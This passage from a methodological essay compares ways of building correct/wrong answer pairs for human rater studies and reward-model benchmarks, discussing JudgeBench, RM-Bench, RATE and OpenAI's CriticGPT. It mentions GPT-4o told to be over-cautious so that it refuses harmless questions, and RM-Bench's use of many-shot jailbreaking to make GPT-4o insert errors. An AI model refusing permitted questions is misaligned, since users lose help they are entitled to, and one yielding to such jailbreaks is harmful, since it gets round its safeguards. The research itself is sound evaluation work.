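Not all preference data consists of separately written answers. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) describes some preference data with three answers, ranking the edited answer first, the chosen answer second and the rejected answer third. For questions about images, annotators compared answers from a pool of models that Meta updated weekly, and could then correct inaccuracies in their chosen answer. Meta also had a language model insert errors into good answers and used the results as rejected answers.

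ByteDance did something similar for Seed1.5-VL, a model that answers questions about images. Annotators ranked several answers, then picked one that needed only a small edit to correct or improve it. According to the *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), this helped make up for a lack of variety among the sampled answers.

These examples weaken the argument for independent pairs less than they first seem to. In both projects, people first chose between answers that models had written separately. Meta ranked the edited answer first because an annotator had improved it, and no new rater compared the two versions blind. Edited answers are therefore relevant to studying what reward models learn from, but they show little about how people choose. The edits were also meant to improve an answer in general, which can mean changing much more than its correctness.

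ByteDance's developers had a further reason to avoid inserted errors when training reward models. They cite several studies in which reward models trained on pairs with inserted errors learned to recognise traces of editing, and so did poorly on other answers. For their automatically built pairs, they therefore sampled several answers to each prompt and had existing models check them against the known answer. This evidence is about reward models, and human raters may not notice such traces.

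### Sampling one model repeatedly

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) made same-model pairs with a method that would also suit a rater study. It used the pairs to test automated judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people, and involved no human raters.

The team began with questions whose answers a program can check: college-level multiple-choice questions, reasoning puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems. They sampled several answers to each question from GPT-4o, and a program marked each answer right or wrong. Because the program sometimes rejected a correct answer for its format, GPT-4o-mini also checked each answer regardless of format, and the team discarded answers on which the two checks disagreed. They kept only questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer. After balancing the subjects, they had 350 pairs: 154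 on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

Tan and colleagues decided against drawing the two answers from different models. A weaker model's mistakes might be too easy to spot, and models have recognisable styles, so a judge could choose by style without checking the answers. Automated judges also tend to favour answers from their own model. Human raters don't have this bias, but obvious mistakes and recognisable styles could distort a study of people too.

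Sampling both answers from one model kept their average lengths nearly equal. The correct answers averaged 562.29 tokens and the wrong ones 561.16, a gap of 0.2%. Tan and colleagues conclude that their method deals effectively with judges' preference for longer answers. However, lengths can still differ within each pair. Suppose the correct answer has 800 tokens and the wrong one 300 in one pair, and the lengths are reversed in another. Both kinds of answer average 550 tokens, but a rater who prefers long answers will choose correctly in the first pair and wrongly in the second. As in the choice model, style differences that balance out overall can still lower the win rate. Researchers should therefore also report the typical length gap within pairs.

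The same applies to other features of style. Two answers from GPT-4o will usually have similar vocabulary and layouts, but one may sound certain where the other hedges. If a model hedges more often when it is wrong, this difference won't balance out across pairs. Supporters of independent pairs wouldn't want to remove it, since raters in practice can use hedging as a clue.

In a rater study, a program's check of the correct answers isn't enough, and an expert should read the working too. Except on the programming problems, Tan and colleagues checked only the final answer, so a model could have reached it by faulty reasoning. Repeated sampling makes lucky guesses more likely. A model guessing at random among ten options has a 57% chance of being right at least once in eight attempts. A careful rater who rejected such an answer for its bad reasoning would be marked wrong.

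Tan and colleagues showed each pair to a judge twice, swapping the order. They counted a judgement as correct if the judge picked the correct answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. A judge that flipped a coin each time would score 25%. One that always favoured the same answer for some irrelevant reason would score about 50%, which Tan and colleagues treat as random guessing. With a simple prompt, GPT-4o scored 50.9%, well above coin-flipping but no better than a consistent preference unrelated to correctness. Researchers can't easily use this rule with people, who may remember the pair, but they can show each order to a different group.

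The choice of model also affects the results. The team repeated the procedure with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced 270 pairs. As a judge, Claude was right on 64.3% of GPT-4o's pairs but only 44.8% of its own. GPT-4o scored slightly lower on Claude's pairs (53.9%) than on its own (56.6%). The team concludes that Claude's pairs are harder in general, and hardest for Claude. The team did not test whether people also find one model's pairs harder than another's.

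### Pairs from different models

Some preference data, such as that in *IndoPref*, contains answers from several models, so raters may be comparing the styles of two models. Chen, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation*, built both same-model and different-model pairs to test automated judges on questions about images. They sampled answers from four models and checked the final answers against the known ones. Some answers contained brief reasoning and others long reasoning, and the team kept the two kinds separate.

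The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the judge picked the correct answer. The averages are simple means over the 20 judges tested, with two modes of the same model counted as two judges.

| Pairs | Gemini 2.5 Pro, same-model | Gemini 2.5 Pro, different-model | Average judge, same-model | Average judge, different-model | Judges that did better on different-model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
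| Brief reasoning | 73.6 | 87.2 | 55.9 | 66.2 | 20 of 20 |
| Long reasoning | 70.0 | 72.5 | 54.4 | 55.6 | 14 of 20 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that same-model pairs are significantly harder. Their figures support this for brief reasoning, where the average gap is ten points. For long reasoning the gap is about one point, and six judges did better on same-model pairs.

Style may explain the gap for brief reasoning. If the stronger of two models wrote the correct answer in 80% of pairs, a judge that always favoured that model's style would be right 80% of the time without checking the facts. But the questions differ too. A same-model pair requires a question that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, whereas different-model pairs can include questions that one model reliably gets right and the other gets wrong. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need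 both kinds of pair for the same questions.

The choice between same-model and different-model pairs depends on the labels the rater study is meant to predict. If developers collect comparisons between different models, their raters can use the models' styles as a clue, and the study should let its raters do the same. If developers compare two answers from the model in training, a study that uses different-model pairs could make raters look more accurate than they are.

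### The questions that drop out

Many questions don't yield a same-model pair, because the model gets them right every time or wrong every time. When Tan and colleagues asked GPT-4o 1,400 multiple-choice questions, only 347 (25%) produced both a correct and a wrong answer. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, only 233 (17%) did.

Lu (2026) met the same limit without human raters in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, which examines whether signals inside a language model track the truth of an answer or only the model's own judgement of it. Lu sampled eight answers to each question from each of four models and kept the questions with at least one correct and one wrong answer. Depending on the model, between 29% and 61% of 5,549 mathematics questions qualified. Lu had removed the questions that a small model solved on all eight attempts, which probably raised these shares.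 Of 17,856 questions about which actor played a film role, only 6% to 21% qualified, perhaps because a model has usually either learned a name or not.

Lu points out that the results apply only to questions that produce both kinds of answer and don't show how common the patterns are in a model's ordinary output. The same limit applies to a rater study, and some arithmetic shows how much it can matter. If a model answers a question correctly with probability q on each attempt, the chance that k separate attempts include at least one correct and one wrong answer is

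P = 1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ

In an invented example, the model nearly always gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 right on some attempts and wrong on others, and nearly always gets 20 wrong. The table compares the wrong answers it would give in one attempt at each question with the pairs a researcher would get from eight attempts at each.

| Questions | Chance of a correct answer (q) | Wrong answers in one attempt each | Share of all wrong answers | Questions giving a pair in eight attempts | Share of all pairs |
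|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 nearly always right | 99% | 0.6 | 2% | 4.6 | 18% |
| 20 uncertain | 50% | 10.0 | 33% | 19.8 | 76% |
| 20 nearly always wrong | 1% | 19.8 | 65% | 1.5 | 6% |

The questions that the model nearly always gets wrong produce 65% of its wrong answers but only 6% of the pairs. If the model has learned a popular myth and repeats it confidently on every attempt, raters who have heard the myth may well accept the answer, but it will almost never appear in the study. The win rate would then mostly describe questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. Raters could do much worse on the questions it nearly always gets wrong, or better if those mistakes are obvious to people.

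Sampling more answers only partly solves the problem. With 64 attempts per question, the share of pairs from the hardest questions rises from 6% to 16%, but a question that the model never answers correctly still can't provide a pair. A second model's correct answers would supply the missing pairs, but its style would distinguish the correct answer from the wrong one in those pairs. Repair works on these questions when the mistake is small enough to fix without rewriting the answer.

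Researchers could instead give more weight to pairs from the hard questions, so that each pair counts in proportion to the number of wrong answers it represents. In the example, a pair from a question the model nearly always gets wrong would have to count about 25 times as much as one from an uncertain question. With only one or two such pairs, the result would depend largely on how raters judged them. The weighting would also require a good estimate of q, which eight attempts can't provide. For example, a question with q = 1% that produces one correct answer in eight looks the same as a question with q = 12.5%.

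Researchers can at least report how many questions remain after each selection step, as Lu does in a table. A rater study could also report how often the model answered each question correctly, with separate win rates for questions it usually gets right and questions it usually gets wrong. If the win rate falls as questions get harder for the model, the overall win rate is probably higher than it would be for the wrong answers people see in ordinary use.

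## The case for using both kinds of pair

Minimal-edit pairs and independent pairs each measure something the other doesn't, which is a reason to collect both. In the choice model, raters choose the correct answer in 69% of minimal-edit pairs but in only 45% of independent pairs where the correct answer is the less appealing one. A researcher with only the first result would conclude that these raters can usually tell right from wrong, and one with only the second would conclude that they can't. Together, the results show that the raters notice errors but give presentation more weight.

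Raters who do badly on both kinds of pair probably need more time or more expertise. Raters who do badly only on independent pairs can already find the errors, so removing the formatting before they see the answers may be enough.

### RM-Bench

The fullest attempt to measure both things is *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), which tests reward models rather than people. Like the JudgeBench team, Liu and colleagues objected to tests that compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's. They took most of their answers from a single model, GPT-4o, and made the wrong ones in several ways.

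| Subject | How the team got the wrong answer | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | GPT-4o inserted a factual error into a correct answer | 129 |
| Mathematics | GPT-4o answered repeatedly, and one attempt was wrong | 529 |
| Programming | GPT-4o answered repeatedly, and one attempt was wrong | 228 |
| Safety, harmless questions that sound alarming | GPT-4o, told to be over-cautious, refused to answer | 157 |
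| Safety, harmful requests | An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer | 284 |

The chat items resemble minimal-edit pairs, and the mathematics and programming items are same-model pairs like those in JudgeBench. The counts are not entirely reliable. The paper's text gives 183 chat items but its table gives 129, and it reports 529 mathematics items from 447 problems despite describing one pair per problem.

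The team got GPT-4o to insert errors through many-shot jailbreaking, which overcomes a model's reluctance by showing it many examples of the unwanted behaviour. The prompt contained 23 corrupted sentences. The instructions were to insert one error at a time, but some of the examples have two. One puts Changchun in the wrong Chinese province and changes its winter sports to spring sports. Human annotators then verified each correct answer and checked that each error had been inserted.

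GPT-4o's answers were usually long and formatted with headings and bold type. Liu and colleagues had it remove the formatting to make a long plain version, then summarise that to make a short one. Each question therefore has three versions of the correct answer and three of the wrong one, which make nine pairings. They sort these into three groups of three and average the reward model's accuracy within each group.

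| | Wrong answer short | Wrong answer long and plain | Wrong answer long and formatted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct answer short** | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| **Correct answer long and plain** | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| **Correct answer long and formatted** | Easy | Easy | Normal |

In the choice model, the style advantage d is positive in the easy pairings, zero in the normal ones and negative in the hard ones. A reward model whose rewards depended only on correctness would get the same score on all three.

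The normal pairings don't match perfectly, however. In an example about Schrödinger's cat, the short answers differ by a single word, "superposition" in the correct one and "entanglement" in the wrong one. The long correct answer also gives Schrödinger's nationality and the year 1935, which the long wrong answer omits. Across the chat items, the long wrong answers are about 16% longer than the long correct ones.

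### What the scores show

Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models in 2024. The model with the highest average score, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on the easy pairings, 74.7% on the normal ones and 46.6% on the hard ones, below the 50% expected from guessing.

The choice model uses the natural logarithm of the odds, which is 1.08 for the normal score, 2.09 for the easy score and −0.14 for the hard score. Correctness was therefore worth about 1.1 points, and a richer style added 1.0 or took away 1.2, so presentation counted about as much as correctness. These weights are rough because a reward model always gives the same answer the same score, and its percentages reflect variation between questions.

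SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct seems to have preferred plainer answers to richer ones, since it scored 57.5% on the easy pairings and 69.4% on the hard ones. A test in which the correct answer was always the plainer one would have ranked it above Skywork's model.

Later scores vary widely. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports the highest average found, 96.0%, for a model trained on 26 million curated pairs plus further pairs whose recorded preferences the team had reversed. In *AdaJudge* (2026), Miao, Liang and Du changed how a reward model combines information from across an answer and trained it on about 40,500 pairs.

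| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, curated pairs only (2025) | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 | 92.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, curated and reversed pairs (2025) | 97.6 | 96.9 | 93.5 | 96.0 |
| AdaJudge, built on Qwen3-8B (2026) | 93.5 | 76.8 | 43.0 | 71.1 |

The best reward models no longer typically have Hard scores below 50%, but some recent models still do. Claims of a new record need checking against the Skywork figures. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang et al., 2026) claims state-of-the-art results with an average of 76.1%, and *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) reports 75.7%, but neither compares its results with Skywork-Reward-V2. *Skill-RM* (2026) lists 92.8% for the Skywork-Reward-V2 model trained only on curated pairs, 91.5% for its own system and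 89.8% for Qwen3.5-27B as an automated judge.

The highest scores may also be inflated by contamination, which happens when test material gets into training data. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) lists RM-Bench among the tests that raise this concern. RM-Bench takes many of its questions from public collections, and a training set of millions of pairs could easily contain some of them.

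An experiment by Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, shows why the three scores are more useful than their average. They trained a reward model, then retrained it with some training pairs weighted more and others less, to raise the hard score and lower the easy one. The hard score rose from 42.4% to 56.6% and the easy score fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The normal score fell by only 1.5 points and the average by 0.4, so the average alone would have hidden the change. By the same rough conversion as before, the weight on style fell by about two-thirds, from 1.1 to 0.4, and the weight on correctness hardly changed.

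Liu and colleagues also tested whether RM-Bench scores predict how well a reward model trains a language model. Using four reward models, they found a correlation of 0.55 with performance on mathematics, programming and safety tasks, compared with 0.21 for RewardBench, an older test whose pairs typically come from one strong and one weak model. Neither correlation is statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.51, respectively). They compared hard scores with mathematics and safety results but normal scores with programming results, which may have raised the correlation.

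The annotators only checked the answers, so the results don't show how people would choose between them. RM-Bench also doesn't allow a direct comparison of the two kinds of pair, even for reward models, because it uses inserted errors for chat questions and repeated sampling for mathematics and programming.

### Rewriting both answers

RM-Bench's short answers went through GPT-4o two more times than its formatted ones, and a language model asked to change one thing may change others. For example, if the editing also improves the spelling, raters may prefer the edited answer for that reason.

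Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a correction for reward models. Suppose a researcher wants to know how some feature of an answer affects its score. The obvious method is to have a language model remove the feature and compare the original with the rewrite. Reber and colleagues have the model rewrite the answer a second time to put the feature back, then compare the two rewrites. If y₀ is the original, y₁ the rewrite without the feature and y₂ the rewrite that restores it, the two estimates of the feature's effect are

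single rewrite: score(y₀) − score(y₁)

double rewrite: score(y₂) − score(y₁)

Any tidying by the rewriter affects both y₁ and y₂, so it cancels out in the second estimate.

An experiment on film reviews tested this with a feature that shouldn't affect the score, whether the review starts with a vowel. Typing errors were added only to the reviews that did. In one example, GPT-4o rewrote a review to start with a consonant and also corrected the typing errors without being asked, which raised the score from −7.6 to −5.6. When GPT-4o then restored the opening vowel, the score stayed at −5.6. The single-rewrite estimate, which compares the original with the first rewrite, suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points, while the double-rewrite estimate, which compares the two rewrites, is correctly zero. With more typing errors, the single-rewrite estimate drifted further from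 zero and the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

The same method may change how we interpret RM-Bench. Reber and colleagues suggest that reward models' apparent preference for length may come mainly from naive comparisons. One model they tested, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, scored 86.5% on RM-Bench's easy pairings and 43.3% on its hard ones, which looks like a strong preference for long, formatted answers. But RM-Bench's short chat answers are about a ninth as long as its long plain ones and leave out information, so a reward model that scores them lower may be responding to the missing information.

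A rater study can also use double rewriting. An editor repairs the wrong answer W to make R, then puts the original error back into R to make a new wrong answer, W′. Raters compare R with W′. Suppose editing adds 0.2 points to an answer's appeal in the choice model. R would then beat W 73% of the time, which overstates the effect of correctness, but it would beat W′ 69% of the time, the true figure. Raters could also compare W′ with W, which contain the same error and differ only through editing. W′ would win 55% of the time, and detecting so small a preference would take about 790 pairs, so rewriting both answers costs less than testing whether editing affects raters' choices.

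The method assumes that the side effects of a rewrite don't depend on its direction. This could fail if editors tend to add an explanation when they correct an error but not when they insert one. The method also assumes that the side effects add the same amount to the scores of right and wrong answers. This could fail if tidy writing makes raters stop checking.

Double rewriting doesn't undo unwanted changes, either. In another review, GPT-4o changed "My girlfriend" to "An ex-girlfriend" so that the text would start with a vowel, then to "My ex-girlfriend" when it reversed the change. The leftover "ex-" made almost no difference to the score, but a similar error in a rater study could change whether an answer is correct, so both rewrites need new gold labels. W′ is also no longer the model's own work, so a study of how often people accept a model's real mistakes should keep W as it is.

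### A four-answer design

The design below is an illustration, not a published study. It puts both kinds of pair on the same question, using four answers:

- W, a wrong answer that the model really gave;
- R, the repair of W;
- C, an independent correct answer from the same model;
- B, which is C with an inserted error.

W and R share one style, and C and B share another. Suppose W's style is one point more appealing on every question, and the choice model's values hold (b = 0.8 and g = 1). The four answers give six comparisons.

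| Comparison | What differs | What it measures | First answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| R against W | Correctness | Effect of correctness in W's style | 69% |
| C against B | Correctness | Effect of correctness in C's style | 69% |
| C against R | Style | Pull of style between two correct answers | 27% |
| B against W | Style | Pull of style between two wrong answers | 27% |
| C against W | Both | Win rate when the wrong answer looks better | 45% |
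| R against B | Both | Win rate when the correct answer looks better | 86% |

In two of the six comparisons, the answers are both right or both wrong, so the researcher can't ask raters which one is correct. The researcher has to ask which answer is better, or which is more likely to be correct, and use the same wording for all six.

The first and third rows predict the fifth. If R beats W 69% of the time, the odds are 69 to 31, or 2.23. If C beats R 27% of the time, the odds are 27 to 73, or 0.37. Multiplying them gives 0.82, which is a win rate of 45% for C against W. The prediction doesn't depend on the quality of the repair. If editing made R more appealing, R's odds against W and against C would rise by the same factor, and the two effects would cancel.

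If the observed rate is far from 45%, correctness and style interact, meaning that the weight raters give to correctness depends on how much the two answers differ in style. For example, if C beat W only 35% of the time, correctness would be worth about 0.4 points in independent pairs, half as much as in minimal-edit pairs, perhaps because raters check less when the answers look different. The comparison thus tests the choice model's assumption that b is the same for both kinds of pair.

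A different interaction would show up in the first two rows if raters found errors more easily in one style than in the other, for instance because C sets out its working more clearly. C would then beat B more often than R beats W, but the prediction for C against W would still hold. Editing could produce a similar gap. If it adds 0.2 points, R beats W 73% of the time and C beats B only 65%, because the edited answer is correct in the first comparison and wrong in the second. Averaging the two log-odds gives 0.8 again, as long as correctness has the same effect in both styles. Reber and colleagues warn that adding a feature can have a substantially different effect from removing it, so researchers should report both rates as well as the average.

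The odds also have to be multiplied separately for each question. Suppose C is the more appealing answer on half the questions and the less appealing one on the other half. C then beats R 50% of the time overall, and the pooled rates predict that it will beat W 69% of the time. The true rate is 65%, as in the even mix described earlier, even though there is no interaction. To avoid mistaking this gap for an interaction, the researcher can fit the choice model to all the ratings at once and let the style difference vary between questions.

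The design also excludes more questions than either method alone, because each question needs both a wrong answer that a small edit can fix and a correct answer from the same model.

### How many ratings it needs

A two-answer study needs about 55 ratings to show that raters favour R over W. Testing for an interaction takes many more, because it involves the uncertainty of three win rates. With n ratings, the log-odds of a win rate p have a variance of about 1/(n·p(1 − p)). For the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, the number of ratings for each comparison is

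n = 7.84 × [sum of 1/(p(1 − p)) over the comparisons] / δ²

where δ is the size of the interaction in points and 7.84 is the 2.8² used earlier.

| What the researcher wants to detect | Comparisons | Ratings for each | Total ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters favour R over W | 1 | 55 | 55 |
| Correctness counts for nothing in independent pairs | 3 | 182 | about 550 |
| Correctness counts for half as much in independent pairs | 3 | 693 | about 2,080 |
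| Correctness counts for half as much in C's style as in W's | 2 | 434 | about 870 |

At three minutes per rating, 55 ratings take under three hours and 2,080 take 104 hours. Both counts also assume that each rating in a comparison comes from a different question and that the style difference is always the same, so a real study would probably need more ratings. A small project can still compare R with W, C with R and C with W, and report all three rates. This separates the effect of correctness from the effect of style, though it can't rule out a moderate interaction between them.

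The same rater shouldn't see a question twice, because someone who has compared R with W knows where the error is and will find it at once when W appears next to C. A rotation solves this. In a study with three comparisons, the researcher splits the questions into three equal blocks and randomly assigns raters to three groups.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | R against W | C against R | C against W |
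| **Group 2** | C against R | C against W | R against W |
| **Group 3** | C against W | R against W | C against R |

Each rater then sees all three comparisons but no question more than once, and every question appears in all three comparisons. If a group has too many questions for one person, several raters can share them. Covering all six comparisons would require six blocks and six groups.

The rotation doesn't stop raters from learning about the study. After a few minimal-edit pairs, a rater may start looking for a single changed word in every pair, and so check independent pairs more carefully than usual. The researcher could show each rater the independent pairs first, though fatigue might then affect the minimal-edit pairs more. Giving each group of raters only one kind of pair avoids both problems, but differences between the groups add to the uncertainty, so the study needs more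 raters.

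## Can an edited answer stand in for a real one?

The four-answer design relies on two edited answers, a repaired answer (R) and an answer with an inserted error (B). R can replace a real correct answer only if the edit changed nothing except correctness. B can replace a real wrong answer only if its error resembles those the model makes on its own. Evidence on the first condition comes from translators and from experiments with training data, and evidence on the second comes mostly from software.

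### Answers that resist a small edit

The train answer was easy to repair because its only error was one sum. Many wrong answers instead include reasons for their conclusion, so an editor can't correct the conclusion without changing the reasons too. An answer to whether 91 is a prime number can have this problem.

| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 91 is odd, its digits don't add up to a multiple of 3, and it doesn't end in 5. So 91 is a prime number. |
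| Only the conclusion changed | 91 is odd, its digits don't add up to a multiple of 3, and it doesn't end in 5. So 91 is not a prime number. |
| Argument repaired too | 91 is odd, its digits don't add up to a multiple of 3, and it doesn't end in 5, but it is 7 times 13. So 91 is not a prime number. |

The second version differs from the wrong answer by one word, and a program that checks only the verdict would mark it correct. But its reasons support the opposite verdict. A rater who doesn't know whether 91 is prime could sensibly prefer the wrong answer, which is at least consistent. If incoherence lowers the correct answer's appeal by one point in the choice model, raters choose it 45% of the time instead of 69%, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that these raters care little about correctness.

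The third version is coherent, but it includes factors that the wrong answer lacks, and readers can check this evidence by multiplying. Whether the version still counts as a minimal edit depends on what the study means by correct. If only the verdict matters, the factors are extra evidence, which is part of style. If the reasoning must also support the verdict, the factors are a necessary part of the edit. The second definition makes more sense for a rater study because raters read the reasoning, but researchers need to choose a definition before editing begins.

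A wrong method is even harder to fix with a minimal edit. Suppose a car drives 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h, and a model averages the two speeds to get 45 km/h. The car actually covers 120 km in three hours, so its average speed is 40 km/h. The editor has to replace almost all of the model's working, which amounts to writing a new answer. The result is an independent pair whose correct answer came from the editor.

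Local slips are easier to repair than wrong methods, so using only repaired pairs can distort the win rate. In an invented example, a model gives 100 wrong answers, 60 with slips and 40 with wrong methods. The editor can repair all the slips but only ten of the wrong methods. If raters choose the correct answer 75% of the time against a slip and 55% of the time against a wrong method, the win rate on the 70 repaired pairs is 72%. It would be 67% if all 100 wrong answers were paired with a correct one. Repair would instead lower the win rate if raters found slips harder to notice than wrong methods, as they might in a long calculation.

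Sampling can't supply a correct alternative if the model uses the same wrong method on every attempt. A researcher can set a maximum edit distance in advance, count the wrong answers that no editor could repair within it, and describe the errors in those answers. Readers would then know which mistakes the win rate leaves out.

### What people change when they correct a text

Editors may make a larger edit when a small one would do. *Correct Me If You Can* (Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler, 2020) compared two ways for people to give feedback on machine translation, marking the wrong words and correcting the translation. Ten native German speakers, eight of them students of translation or interpreting, worked on English TED talks that a program had translated into German. Each person marked 100 sentences, corrected another 100, and could choose the method for 100 more.

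The annotators changed more than twice as many words in the correction task as they marked in the marking task. They left 273 sentences (26%) alone when marking and only 3 (0.3%) when correcting. The starting translations were of similar quality according to an automatic measure, so the correction task itself seems to have made people edit more. Correcting a sentence also took about five times as long as marking one.

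Annotators couldn't mark a missing word or a wrong word order, so some of the extra changes were needed. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was also lower for marking (0.20) than for correcting (0.54). The gap of more than two to one between corrections and marks is therefore a rough guide to over-editing. But Kreutzer and colleagues also read the corrected translations and found changes to sentences that were already accurate and fluent.

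One of their examples shows how this happens. The English was "It was a thick forest", and the program chose the German word *dick*, which suits a thick book but not a forest. Replacing it with *dicht* (dense) would have fixed the sentence, but the annotator also changed the plain opening *Es war* (it was) to the more formal *Es handelte sich um*. In a paired rater study, a rater might choose the corrected sentence for its vocabulary or its tone.

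Conversely, editors sometimes fixed the obvious faults in a sentence but missed an error of meaning that read smoothly. The researchers compare this to the game of telephone. When a talk mentioned software called "cadnano", the program wrote "Caboano", and the name was still wrong after editing. In another sentence, the speaker says that she looks at the chemistry of "the ocean today", meaning the present-day ocean. The program translated this as looking at the ocean's chemistry today, and the editor changed it to researching the chemistry every day.

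This evidence bears directly on repair because human annotators were correcting real model mistakes. It covers only editors, though, since no raters compared the translations before and after editing. In a rater study, over-editing would usually raise the repaired answer's win rate by making it more polished, while a missed error would leave both answers wrong and give raters who notice it no good reason to choose either.

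As a partial remedy, one person could mark the words that make the answer wrong, and a second could rewrite only those words, asking permission for any other change. An expert who hasn't seen the original could check the result, since someone who has just read the wrong version may miss the same error if it remains.

### Edits that cover too little and leave traces

After Kaushik and colleagues, other researchers asked whether programs trained on minimal edits also do better on new kinds of text. In Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, the task was again to say whether a second sentence follows from a first. The researchers trained a language model, RoBERTa, on one of three sets:

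- 8,300 examples, made up of 1,700 originals and crowd workers' edits of them;
- 8,300 unedited examples;
- the 1,700 originals alone.

They tested the model on sentences from other sources, such as fiction and government documents.

Training on the edited set gave no better results than training on an unedited set of the same size. It did beat training on the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits helped, but newly written examples would have helped as much. On test items with the phrase "and false is not true" added, which doesn't change the meaning, the model trained on edits did worse than the other two. Huang and colleagues suggest a lack of variety as one reason. An edited sentence repeats most of its original, and the edited set contained only about 70% as many distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences as the unedited one.

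*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains this more fully. In its example, a picture caption about two children eating pizza implies the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something". A worker reverses the label by changing "eating" to "drinking". Changing "two" to "three" would also have reversed it, so the number matters as much as the verb. But in the edited data the verb changes with the label while "two children" appears under both labels, so a program learns that the number is irrelevant. Kaushik's edits taught a program to ignore "horror" in the same way. The method removes every clue that the editor left unchanged, including the genuine ones.

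Joshi and He proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that training on such edits can be worse than training on no edits if the clues that editors changed carry too little of the total information. They then sorted the crowd workers' real edits by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time, always with 1,400 examples. The table gives the percentage of test items RoBERTa labelled correctly, averaged over five runs.

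| Training examples | Tested on swapped words | Tested on inserted words | Tested on added or removed negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
| Edits that swap words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Edits that insert words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Edits that replace short phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on one type of edit helped with that type and usually hurt with others. Replacing short phrases was the exception, probably because that category is broad and includes many word swaps. When Joshi and He added more types while holding the number of examples fixed, accuracy on text from other sources rose. Adding more edits of the usual mix helped only up to about 2,000 examples, after which unedited data did better. Howard and colleagues report that, for film reviews, looser rewrites made better training data than minimal edits, though the rewrites still had to stay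 fairly close to the originals.

Crowd workers who needed a contradiction often added a word such as "not", so negation was even more strongly associated with contradiction in the edited data than in the original. On items designed to catch a program that relies on this association, accuracy fell from 57.5% with unedited training data to 49.6% with edited data.

All these scores come from models learning from edits. Raters in a paired study aren't being trained, so a rater who sees only edited verbs won't forget that numbers matter. Huang and colleagues still recommend edited items for testing, as opposed to training. The editors' behaviour does carry over, because they were people. They preferred certain kinds of change, so a win rate on edited pairs is an average over the changes they happened to choose. They also left traces in the text. If the repaired answer is usually the one containing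 "not" or "however", raters may come to favour it without checking whether it is correct.

Before recruiting raters, a researcher can look for traces of editing by training a simple word-counting program to tell edited answers from the originals, then testing it on questions it hasn't seen. Accuracy near 50% means that no common word distinguishes the edited answers. If accuracy is high, the researcher should check which words the program relied on, because some may belong to the facts being corrected.

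### OpenAI's inserted bugs

Error insertion needs a different check because the wrong answer is now the artificial one. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI give the most detailed account in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on faults in code, to help people rate ChatGPT's answers. Training it required people to judge which of several critiques was best, which is hard if nobody knows what is wrong with the code.

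The researchers paid contractors to put bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, a process they called tampering. They did this because people choose between critiques partly on style, contractors may be unable to verify an obscure claim or notice what a critique missed, and much of ChatGPT's code has no serious fault to find. With a known bug, a contractor could check whether each critique mentioned it. Editing ChatGPT's own code also kept the programs close to what the model normally writes, which using an existing collection of bugs would not have done.

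After inserting a bug, the contractor described it as if reporting it in a code review. The contractor was also asked to confirm that a critic model missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but McAleese and colleagues say it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the research team and the critics. They replaced the critic with a newer one twice during the project.

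The rule is likely to exclude only bugs that the critic finds nearly every time. If the critic catches a bug with probability c on each attempt, the chance that it misses the bug at least once in three attempts is 1 − c³. A bug it catches half the time therefore has an 88% chance of passing, and one it catches 80% of the time has a 49% chance. Still, the rule ties the bugs to one model's weaknesses, which Gardner and colleagues tried to avoid.

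The team then checked whether tampering left obvious signs by training classifiers, which they called discriminators, to detect tampered code. Small models struggled, and larger ones did steadily better. McAleese and colleagues took the small models' difficulty as confirmation that no trivial sign revealed the bugs.

The larger models' success is harder to interpret, because a classifier can spot tampered code either by noticing the editing or by finding the bug. To separate the two, contractors could make harmless changes to some programs, such as rewriting a line without altering what it does. If a classifier could tell those programs from untouched ones, the editing must be leaving a trace. The comparison of W′ with W, two versions of a wrong answer that differ only through editing, uses the same logic.

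### Are inserted bugs harder to find?

McAleese and colleagues compared the inserted bugs with a second set, which they called human-detected. These came from ChatGPT answers that a rater had marked down during ordinary training work, citing a clear problem. The inserted bugs were harder for people to catch and more severe on average.

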